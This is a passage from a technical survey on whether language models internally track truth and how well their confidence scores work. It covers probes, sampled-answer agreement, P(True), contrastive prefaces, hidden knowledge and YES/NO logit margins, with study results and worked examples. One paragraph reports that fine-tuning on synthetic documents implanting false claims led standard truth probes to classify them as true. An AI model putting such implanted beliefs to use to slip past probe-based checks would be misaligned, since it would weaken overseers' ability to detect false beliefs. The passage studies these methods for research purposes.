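Models' preference for reliable sources is easy to override, though. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found no model that consistently favoured reliable sources when two documents in the prompt disagreed.

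*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that the truth direction overlapped little with the direction for an era's beliefs, so the truth direction also can't simply represent what the current author would say.

### Falsehoods that stand beside truths

The accounts also predict a weak signal where writers mix common falsehoods with truths, as when an accurate article about nutrition repeats a popular myth. Suppose the second pair in the toy world shares the first pair's truth bit only half the time and otherwise gets a new one. A correct first pair then raises the probability of the correct second attribute from 0.80 to only 0.90, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.41. The average reduction in surprisal, and with it the incentive to track truth, falls by almost four fifths, from 0.47 to 0.10.

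The toy world also makes falsehoods easier to recognize than they often are. Its errors are random, so the correct attribute is always the one that most often follows its subject. People who share a real misconception tend to give the same wrong answer, and that answer fits with other claims. The toy world has only one kind of fact and no logical relations between facts, such as the rule that a city in France is in Europe.

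In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how much the consistency of errors matters. He trained models on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the probability of all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce. A model that copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50 percent of their combined probability.

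When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent. When the errors all followed one false rule, it gave the correct solution 49 percent, so it did not favor the truth. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, though they did favor the correct solutions over one false rule of a different design. These results concern the models' output probabilities, and the training data did not group true solutions with other true ones. The results suggest that the training objective does little to make a model favor a truth over an equally common and consistent falsehood.

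Clustering alone would not identify which claims are true. In Andreas's encyclopedia, a network can learn which of two consistent groups wrote an article, but nothing in the text indicates which group is right. A large model might judge this by how often each claim appears, or by how well it fits with the rest of the training data. In both cases the signal would follow what the data supports, which may be false.

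*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that further training on synthetic documents that treated false claims as fact often led standard truth probes, which are trained on ordinary true and false statements, to classify those claims as true. Probes trained specifically to distinguish the implanted claims from real facts could still do so, except for the most plausible claims. In most cases, the training had therefore left a detectable difference between implanted claims and real facts, but the standard probes often did not detect it.

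## When output probabilities are good estimates of correctness

A model's outputs, like its internal vectors, can carry information about truth. When a model trained only to predict text is sampled several times on the same question, the share of short answers that agree is usually a well-calibrated estimate of the chance that the shared answer is right. Later training with rewards or human preferences tends to make this estimate too high. The probability a model assigns to a statement's words is a weaker guide to whether the statement is true, but comparing that probability after two different prefaces reveals some of the information it carries about truth.

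A good confidence score needs both calibration and discrimination (the ranking ability that AUROC measures). Several methods below do well on one and badly on the other.

### Three probabilities for one answer

Suppose we ask a model "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. It answers "Canberra" twice, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" twice, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once. Suppose also that these frequencies match the model's probabilities, and that we then ask the model in separate prompts whether each city is the correct answer.

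| Answer | Likelihood of the most common wording | Share of samples with this meaning | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Sydney | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

"Sydney" is the most likely string because the model always words that answer the same way. Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings makes Canberra the most likely answer. P(True) also ranks Canberra first, but with much higher confidence. The three P(True) values add up to 1.35, which is possible because the model judges each city in a separate prompt.

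Of the three, likelihood takes the least extra computation, since the model already computes it while writing. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared likelihood with correctness in Qwen and OLMo models on six benchmarks, including mathematics, medicine and programming. Across the questions in a benchmark, likelier answers were usually right more often, but among answers to the same question, likelihood was not consistently related to correctness. Changing the sampling settings to make a model write likelier answers did not reliably make it more accurate.

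The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of this difference. Models tend to answer easy questions correctly and assign those answers high probability, but difficulty doesn't vary among a model's answers to the same question. Likelihood may therefore help decide which questions to pass to a human expert, but it is a poor way to choose among several answers to the same question.

Even across questions, likelihood and correctness are less closely related than some reported correlations suggest. Zenn and Geiping sorted answers into ten groups by likelihood and correlated the groups' averages, which hides most of the variation between individual answers. For base models, the relationship was negative on a benchmark that tests instruction following.

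### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True) in a study of Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They first found that the larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where a single letter stands for each answer. But replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. Choosing well among given options therefore did not show that the models could judge an answer on its own.

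The prompt for this test contained a question, a proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to the first option. When the proposed answers came from existing tests, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on this task, except that it was overconfident when P(True) was near 0 or 1.

Models were less accurate when judging their own answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it judges right and wrong.

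Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them helped on short-answer tasks. It helped less with computer programs and worked solutions to mathematics problems.

The researchers also introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which a model estimates before answering. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict, through an extra output, how often it would be right. On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864.

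The arithmetic results show how a model can do well on discrimination or calibration without doing well on both. The table includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. It is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.25 for a confidence of 50 percent on every question.

| Training of the P(IK) predictor | AUROC on arithmetic | Brier score on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
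| Trivia only | 0.928 | 0.194 |
| Trivia, arithmetic, code and story completion | 0.987 | 0.042 |

The trivia-trained predictor ranked arithmetic problems well, but its probabilities were far from the actual success rates. The predictor might also have learned which questions are hard for any model, so Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so its predictions partly reflected what it could answer itself.

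### How later models compare on P(True)

Later models often rank their answers fairly well, but their stated probabilities can be badly off. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, asked five open models whether their answers were correct and computed

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

On trivia questions, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.86, while the expected calibration error was between 0.18 and 0.41. Across the tasks, the models' confidence tended to be near 0 or 1.

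*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compared P(True) with likelihood in five models. The table gives the AUROCs for two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Ministral-3-3B.

| Model and questions | P(True) | Likelihood | Likelihood averaged per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, common misconceptions | 0.708 | 0.479 | 0.527 |
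| GPT-4.1, academic subjects | 0.622 | 0.565 | 0.592 |
| GPT-4.1, medical exams | 0.639 | 0.633 | 0.670 |
| Ministral, common misconceptions | 0.572 | 0.570 | 0.565 |
| Ministral, academic subjects | 0.669 | 0.604 | 0.631 |
| Ministral, medical exams | 0.652 | 0.621 | 0.696 |

P(True) had its largest advantage when GPT-4.1 answered questions about misconceptions, where likely text is often false. On the medical questions, averaged likelihood did slightly better for both models. The comparison is not exact, because P(True) scored one answer per question while the likelihood methods chose theirs from four samples.

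GPT-4.1 gave nearly twice as many correct answers as Ministral, but its P(True) scores were better on only one of the three sets. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that calibration is largely independent of model size. However, they used AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones (discrimination), not how closely the scores match the actual rate of correct answers (calibration).

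On some tasks P(True) barely works. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for three models answering questions about tables. One of them, a Gemini model, scored 0.507 with P(True) but 0.812 when it stated its confidence in words. A weak P(True) score can therefore result from how researchers ask for the model's confidence, even when the model's output contains a better signal.

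### Why agreement among answers can be calibrated

Next-token training does not explicitly reward a model for predicting how often its answers are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why it can nevertheless produce this kind of calibration. They use a function $B$ that assigns every answer $z$ to a question $x$ to a group with the same meaning. The probability of meaning $k$ is the total probability of its wordings:

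$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} P(z \mid x)$$

The model's semantic confidence is the largest of these probabilities. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where this confidence is 70 percent, the leading answer is right 70 percent of the time. The researchers estimate the confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the largest group's share.

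Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 70 percent on some set of questions, but its leading answers are right only 60 percent of the time. Leaving aside the choice of wording, its average surprisal is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$$

The model could lower this loss to 0.673 by scaling down the probabilities of all wordings of its leading answer until they total 60 percent, and scaling up the rest. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such rescaling based on its confidence would reduce its loss.

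The rest of the explanation is a conjecture, supported by proofs of weaker claims. It assumes that training on text finds improvements that are easy to learn. The rescaling should be easy to learn if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. The model needs this prediction from the start because it has to adjust the first token's probabilities before the answer is determined, but it does not need to identify the correct answer.

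That condition plausibly holds for a short answer about a capital city. It often fails with chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation. The argument also requires training that minimizes surprisal, so it does not cover models that developers have further trained to earn rewards or satisfy preferences. Such models could still be calibrated, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

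Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, regardless of size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The table shows the smoothed expected calibration error for Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, most of them competition-level.

| Form of answer | Base model | After post-training |
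|---|---|---|
| Word or number | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| Sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.203 | 0.126 |

An error of 0.947 means that the post-trained model almost always repeated the same answer when asked again, and that this answer was almost always wrong. With chain-of-thought, post-training was associated with a lower error, so neither post-training nor chain-of-thought always worsens calibration.

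Chain-of-thought can also make a model underconfident. On grade-school mathematics, the most common answer from base models was almost always right but often held only a modest lead over the others. If the right answer came up in 60 percent of samples on every question, majority vote would be 100 percent accurate and the calibration error would be 0.4.

The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They added small sets of weights to Qwen2.5 base models and trained those weights to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. The original model was well calibrated where these predictions were accurate. The large prediction errors came mostly from chain-of-thought, as expected under the theory. The test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer format.

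### The limits of agreement as confidence

Semantic calibration is a property of a model's answers to a whole set of questions. Wang, Xiao and colleagues point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) that a model can give the same wrong answer to a question every time. The model can still be calibrated, but only if such cases are rare enough among the questions it always answers the same way. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory allows poor calibration on common misconceptions, because a test made up of misconceptions is unlike ordinary training text.

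Measuring agreement across only a few samples also tends to overestimate confidence. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. Its true confidence is 50 percent, but one answer will usually come up more often by chance. The more common answer makes up 62 percent of ten samples on average, and 56 percent of 50 samples.

Wang and colleagues reduce this bias by choosing the most common answer in one batch and measuring its frequency in another. In the example, the second batch gives 50 percent on average. In tests on five commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, this method usually had a lower calibration error than the confidence the models stated in words. It works without access to token probabilities but requires many answers to each question. Semantic entropy, a related measure used to detect errors, measures how widely a model's answers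 vary in meaning.

### What post-training does to calibration

A simple case shows why training with rewards leads to overconfidence. Suppose that on some type of question one answer is right 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, and that the model can't tell which case it faces. If it gives the first answer with probability $p$ and earns 1 for each right answer, its expected reward is

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

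The average reward is highest when $p$ is 1, whereas the average surprisal is lowest when $p$ is 0.6. Common training methods limit how much a model can change at each step, but the reward still pushes it towards certainty.

Xie and colleagues compared three kinds of further training on Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same next-token objective as the initial training, reduced the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, made confidence less reliable, as did further reinforcement learning. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included examples of self-evaluation, so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks.

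Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in three related Mistral models. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference optimization. Calibration therefore depends more on the training objective than on whether a model can follow instructions.

Some miscalibration is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which looked very overconfident. Dividing the logits by 2.5 before applying softmax, known as raising the temperature, largely fixed their calibration on three tests. With two options, this adjustment turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 and one of 0.90 into 0.71.

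The adjustment preserves the order of the probabilities in the two-option case, so it can't change the AUROC of P(True). It can correct a model that is overconfident in all its answers, but it can't help one that is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that calibration also accounts for much of probes' advantage over direct questions in two older models.

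### Scoring one claim after two prefaces

Minimal pairs keep most of a sentence the same so that influences such as word frequency and style largely cancel. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) keep the whole claim the same and change the text before it. They measure the claim's likelihood once after "The following statement is factually true:" and once after the same preface with "false" in place of "true". If the claim is more likely after the first preface, that counts as evidence that the claim is true.

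The researchers use five pairs of prefaces. With $t_k$ and $f_k$ for the true and false prefaces in pair $k$, and $L$ for the number of tokens in claim $y$, the contrastive factual evidence is

$$E(y) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\log P(y \mid t_k) - \log P(y \mid f_k)}{L}$$

A rare name lowers both likelihoods by about the same amount, so most of its effect disappears in the subtraction. The following invented numbers show how this can reverse a ranking:

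| Claim | Average log-probability after "true" | After "false" | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso | −3.2 | −3.6 | 0.4 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.3 |

The false claim about Sydney is the likelier text after either preface, but only the claim about Ouagadougou becomes more likely after the "true" preface. To turn evidence into confidence, Srey and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

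$$\text{confidence} = \sigma\left(E(y) + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of claims that are true. If it is one half, the second term is zero, and the two claims get confidences of 0.60 and 0.43. Strictly, Bayes' rule uses the total evidence, not the average per token. A ten-token claim with average evidence of 0.4 has total evidence of 4, which would give a confidence of 0.98. Averaging therefore keeps confidence close to 0.5.

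Srey and colleagues tested the method on about 6,000 statements in each of eight languages, using base and instruction-tuned versions of 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters. These are the average results for English:

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive factual evidence | 0.778 | 0.158 |
| P(True), normalized against "False" | 0.744 | 0.236 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.725 | 0.294 |
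| Maximum sequence probability | 0.552 | 0.123 |

The last method, another score based on likelihood, had the best calibration and by far the worst discrimination. Someone choosing a method by calibration error alone would pick a score that hardly separates true statements from false ones.

Most of the improvement over likelihood alone comes from comparing the likelihoods after the "true" and "false" prefaces. Averaged over all languages, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.631 after the "true" prefaces and 0.603 after the "false" ones, while the difference between the two likelihoods had an AUROC of 0.689. A model's likelihoods therefore contain truth-related information that a suitable comparison can extract without labelled statements, a trained probe or access to internal vectors.

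As with probes, that information may reflect what people commonly believe rather than what is true. Tests on misconceptions could help check this. The study's statements were short and covered simple facts about subjects such as cities, animals and inventions.

The contrast's advantage over P(True) also depends on the model and the prompt. Across languages, normalized P(True) did better in base models given plain text, with an AUROC of 0.782 against 0.736 for the contrast. Instruction tuning and the usual chat formatting together lowered both scores, but the contrast fell less, to 0.652, while P(True) fell to 0.550.

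### Low calibration error in Hindi and Thai

The contrast had an AUROC of only 0.581 in Hindi and 0.601 in Thai. Normalized P(True) did slightly better, at 0.640 and 0.628. Yet the contrast's calibration errors in these two languages, 0.060 and 0.064, were its lowest in any language. Its Brier scores were 0.248 and 0.246, almost the same as the 0.25 that results from assigning 50 percent confidence to every statement. When about half the statements are true, assigning 50 percent to all of them is well calibrated but doesn't help identify the false ones.

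At least part of the problem is that the models have trouble accessing facts in Hindi that they can recognize in English. Srey and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-4B to give Hindi statements the same contrastive evidence as their English translations, without telling it which statements were true. On other Hindi statements about the same topics, AUROC rose from 0.570 to 0.705, compared with 0.879 in English.

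Calibration also depends on the assumed share of true claims. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10 to 90 percent but kept assuming that half were false, the calibration error rose to as much as 0.4. Using the correct share brought the error as low as 0.04. It left AUROC unchanged, because the correction adds the same amount to the evidence for every claim. Someone checking a model's writing would seldom know this share in advance, and it could differ between an article on a famous city and one on an obscure village.

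## Whether internal signals say more than the model's outputs

Whether a model's internal vectors contain more information than its outputs depends on which outputs researchers compare them with. One is the probability the model assigns to a written answer. Others are its replies when asked how confident it is or whether its answer is correct, and the probabilities of those replies.

After a model answers a question, its vectors contain an evaluation of the answer that is clearly distinct from the answer's likelihood. The model can also express much of this evaluation in its output when prompted, but probes trained on the vectors often evaluate answers more accurately. Researchers disagree about whether this is because the vectors contain knowledge that the outputs lack, or because the probes benefit from labelled training examples, better-placed thresholds and clues in the visible text.

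### One signal or two

People often notice a mistake just after making it. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares two kinds of explanation for how people judge their own decisions. In a first-order model, a single internal signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. In a second-order model, confidence depends on another signal at least partly separate from the one that determined the answer.

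In their example, a person decides whether something is moving left ($d = -1$) or right ($d = 1$). The person receives a noisy signal $X$ with mean $d$ and standard deviation $s$, and answers "right" if $X$ is above zero. If both directions are equally common, first-order confidence is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|X|/s^2}}$$

This can never fall below 0.5, because the person would have given the other answer if the signal had favoured it. With $s = 1$ and $X = 0.05$, it is 0.52, so the person is very unsure but still considers their answer slightly more likely.

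Suppose that after answering "right", the person receives a separate, equally noisy signal of −1.5. Alone, this signal would give "right" a probability of 0.05. But the person's own answer is also evidence, since such answers are correct 84 percent of the time. Combining the two gives a probability of 0.21, so the person can conclude that the answer was probably wrong.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models, with the log-probability of the answer's tokens as the first-order signal. The models use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so likelihood normally gives no reason to prefer a different answer. The analogy is loose because trivia questions have more than two possible answers. If the most likely answer has a probability of only 0.3, likelihood alone can show that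 it is probably wrong, though not which answer would be better. A more useful test is whether a model's later evaluation contains information that likelihood lacks.

### A verdict formed before anyone asks

Kumaran and colleagues gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B. The model answered each in a few words and chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, to be answered Y or N. They then asked for a second answer.

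An answer's log-probability predicted the model's Y or N verdict on it with an AUROC of 0.668. Adding the confidence the model had stated earlier raised this to 0.832. Among wrong answers, stated confidence alone reached 0.737, while log-probability was at chance (0.481), so low likelihood does not explain why the model caught some of its errors.

The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the verdict from the vector at the line break just after the answer, which comes before the request to check the answer. At layer 30 of 62, the AUROC was 0.986 for all answers and 0.958 for wrong ones. The verdict was therefore largely settled before the request.

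They looked at the line break because of an earlier study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), in which Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues moved the vector at this position from the run for one answer into the run for another. Moving a vector from a low-confidence answer into the run for a high-confidence one lowered the model's stated confidence, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Moving vectors between answers with similar confidence did not produce this shift. The effect peaked at layer 26, while the position just before the model states its confidence became important only at later layers. The model seems to evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete and retrieve the result when asked.

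The later study used similar interventions on the verdict. The researchers measured the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by $d'$, the gap between the two in standard deviations, inferred from how often the model accepts each. Replacing the answer's token vectors at the input with averages lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09, almost eliminating this ability. Restoring only the original line-break vector at layer 30 recovered 74 percent of the loss. Probes could also read the verdict at several later positions, but restoring the original vectors at the two positions the researchers tested recovered nothing.

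Replacing the line break's vector with an average had no effect, so the model does not depend on the line break alone. The last token of the answer carries much of the same information. At layer 27, disrupting that token left a $d'$ of 0.82, and disrupting the line break as well left 0.31.

### A separate signal is not always a more accurate one

The score of 0.986 measures how well a probe predicts the model's reply about its answer, not how well it predicts whether that answer is right. Stated confidence was better calibrated than log-probability, with an error of 0.13 against 0.20, but it was no better at separating right first answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.76.

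The model was also lenient in judging its own answers, accepting 98 percent of the right ones and 68 percent of the wrong ones. Since about three quarters of the answers were right, it rejected roughly 570 wrong answers and 110 right ones. Its rejections were therefore fairly reliable warnings, but it missed two thirds of its errors.

The model did better on wrong answers that another model had written. When the prompt presented these as a candidate's answers, $d'$ was 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones, compared with 1.67 for the model's own answers in the main experiment. Its tendency to reply Y also weakened. A model's own errors are a hard test because the model already favored them over other answers. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that models judge other models' answers more accurately than their own.

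Asking for a second answer raised accuracy from 75.5 to 79.2 percent. The model changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 percent of those it had accepted. About a third of the changed answers were right. Neither stated confidence (0.524) nor the strength of the verdict (0.531) predicted well which changes would succeed. The line-break probe was better but still weak, at 0.614. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, the probe reached 0.774, compared with 0.568 for the outputs.

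This last result is the study's best evidence that the vectors contain information the outputs lack. But the second answers often included written reasoning, which the instructions for the first answers had ruled out. Some of the corrections may therefore come from that reasoning rather than from an evaluation the model had already stored.

Stated confidence can also be nearly useless. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits an Apple model that runs on users' devices. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99 percent and had AUROCs close to chance (0.5), at 0.529 on trivia questions and 0.519 on mathematics questions. On the trivia questions, checking whether five sampled answers agreed gave an AUROC 0.194 higher than the best score that used a single answer.

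### Answers that a model can recognize but rarely writes

A model might also recognize a correct answer that it hardly ever produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge and give it a precise definition. Let $A$ be the correct answers to a question $q$, including different wordings, and let $W$ be plausible wrong ones. For any score $S$, the model's knowledge of the answer is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

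$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\bigr]$$

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal vectors gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities. Because $K$ compares answers to the same question, a score can't get a high $K$ just by detecting which questions are hard.

One of the paper's example questions for Gemma 2 9B is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

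| Answer | Correct | Likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

The two correct and four wrong answers form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Likelihood ranks the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight. However, the probe scores both correct answers below 0.5, so a user who rejected every answer below that threshold would reject all six.

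Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe had the highest average $K$ for every model and type of question. On average, it was 40 percent above the best output score, which was always P(True). The gap was 57 percent in Gemma but only 14 percent in Llama, because P(True) was strong there.

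In 7.2 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model gave it a probability below 1 percent and produced no correct answer in 1,000 samples. A probe that only chooses among samples can't select these missing answers, which limits how much it can help. Picking the answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2 percent under greedy decoding to 23.7 percent. Adding the missing correct answers by hand raised it to 32.0 percent.

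Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined how a model can lose an answer in this way. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on factual questions and looked only at the first token of the answer. In many failures, they could decode the correct token from the middle layers, but a different token had a higher logit at the end. Common tokens tend to start with an advantage at that stage, so a rare correct token needs more support from the question to get the highest logit.

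Ruscio and Thompson then raised the support for the correct token to the level typical of the model's successes. In most of the models, this made the correct token the top choice in the majority of failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong. Decoding a correct token is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may be unable to complete the answer even after a correct start.

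Other evidence of hidden knowledge does not require a probe. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that the strongest ones have stored nearly all of these facts but often fail to recall them. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not give directly.

Another paper titled *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer as a cue. The cue recovered about 60 percent of the failures that reasoning could also recover, and 27 to 34 percent of the others. A cue gives away part of the answer, so some recoveries are probably good guesses. But the overlap with reasoning suggests that both methods often retrieve something the model had learned.

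### How a probe's training affects the comparison

A probe learns from labelled examples, but researchers usually question the model without giving it any. Liu and colleagues examined how much this difference matters in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On a set of factual claims, GPT-J's direct answers were 50.4 percent accurate, while a probe was 71.0 percent accurate. The figures were 84.1 and 88.6 percent on science questions, and 61.8 and 62.5 percent on general yes-or-no questions.

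Liu and colleagues compared the confidence of the probe and the direct answer on questions where the two disagreed. Often the direct answer was confident and wrong while the probe was uncertain, which is a difference in calibration. In other cases, each method did better on different questions. Averaging the two raised GPT-J's accuracy on the science questions to 90.5 percent, so the outputs must have contained some information that the probe missed.

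If a model represented the truth but wrote something else, one would expect cases where its answer was confidently wrong and the probe was confidently right. Such cases were rare except on the factual claims. But on those claims the probe also made many errors, and the model's verdicts were about as accurate as always giving the same answer on a balanced set. The researchers thought a better prompt would probably change the results on these claims.

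They also trained GPT2-XL itself on some correct answers. Its direct answers then beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 points on the factual claims, but the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the yes-or-no questions. Part of a probe's usual advantage therefore seems to come from its training examples.

This objection may also apply to Gekhman's probe, which was trained on labelled answers to other questions, whereas P(True) came from a prompt. The calibration objection does not apply, because $K$ depends only on how a score ranks the answers to each question.

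### A model that answers YES to everything

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They gave models the premises of a logical argument and a possible conclusion, and asked them to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest each differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as a negation or a swap of two names.

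Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES to all 1,200 prompts, so its accuracy was 50 percent. But a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on forms of argument the probe had not been trained on. Judging by these two numbers, the model's activations seem to contain a lot of information about validity that its answers don't reflect.

Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin between the logits of the two replies:

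$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

When it has to choose between these words, the model replies YES whenever the margin $m$ is above zero. Every margin was above zero, so the model always replied YES, but the margins tended to be higher for valid conclusions. Ranking the conclusions by margin gave an AUROC of 0.887, without a probe or any training.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 4.1, 3.4 and 2.7, and three invalid ones have margins of 3.0, 2.2 and 1.9. The model replies YES to all six and gets three right. Yet there are nine ways to pair a valid and an invalid conclusion, and the valid one has the higher margin in eight of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. If the model replied YES only when the margin was above 2.5, it would get five of the six right.

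In the real data, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The researchers chose a new threshold using 29 of the 30 forms of argument and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each form. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, and it requires no labels if half of the conclusions are known to be valid.

Giving the model four worked examples also raised its accuracy to about 81 percent, mostly for the same reason. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero, while the AUROC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893.

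The difference between the probe and the margin shrank in larger models:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a new threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage was only 0.008. That model's free replies were less accurate than the 4-billion-parameter model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO, so its poor score was again not due to a lack of knowledge.

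Both the probe and the margin may partly detect plausibility. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe on the small model still had an AUROC of 0.817. Negating a sensible conclusion often makes it sound odd even without the premises. For conclusions that only swapped who did what to whom, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.915 with the premises to 0.592 without them, so in those cases it was mostly detecting whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

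To rule out plausibility as an explanation, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at certain coordinates, since wrong coordinates look as plausible as right ones. On short paths, the AUROC was 0.587 for the smallest model's margin and 0.704 for the probe. The gap of nearly 0.12 is larger than any in the table, and changing the threshold can't close it. On longer paths, both scores were near chance, which suggests that the model had not computed the answer.

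The output also depends on how the prompt labels the replies. When arbitrary letters replaced words such as YES and NO, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version. The model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but attached the letters the wrong way round. Moving the threshold could not fix this either.

Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, found a similar bias with three possible replies, but a larger gap remained after they corrected it. Qwen3.5-9B answered "unknown" to 999 of 1,000 logic questions, although "true", "false" and "unknown" were correct equally often. On one question whose correct answer was "true", that reply had a log-probability of −5.89, compared with −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 3.25 to the score of "true" on every question raised it to −2.64 on this one, the highest of the three.

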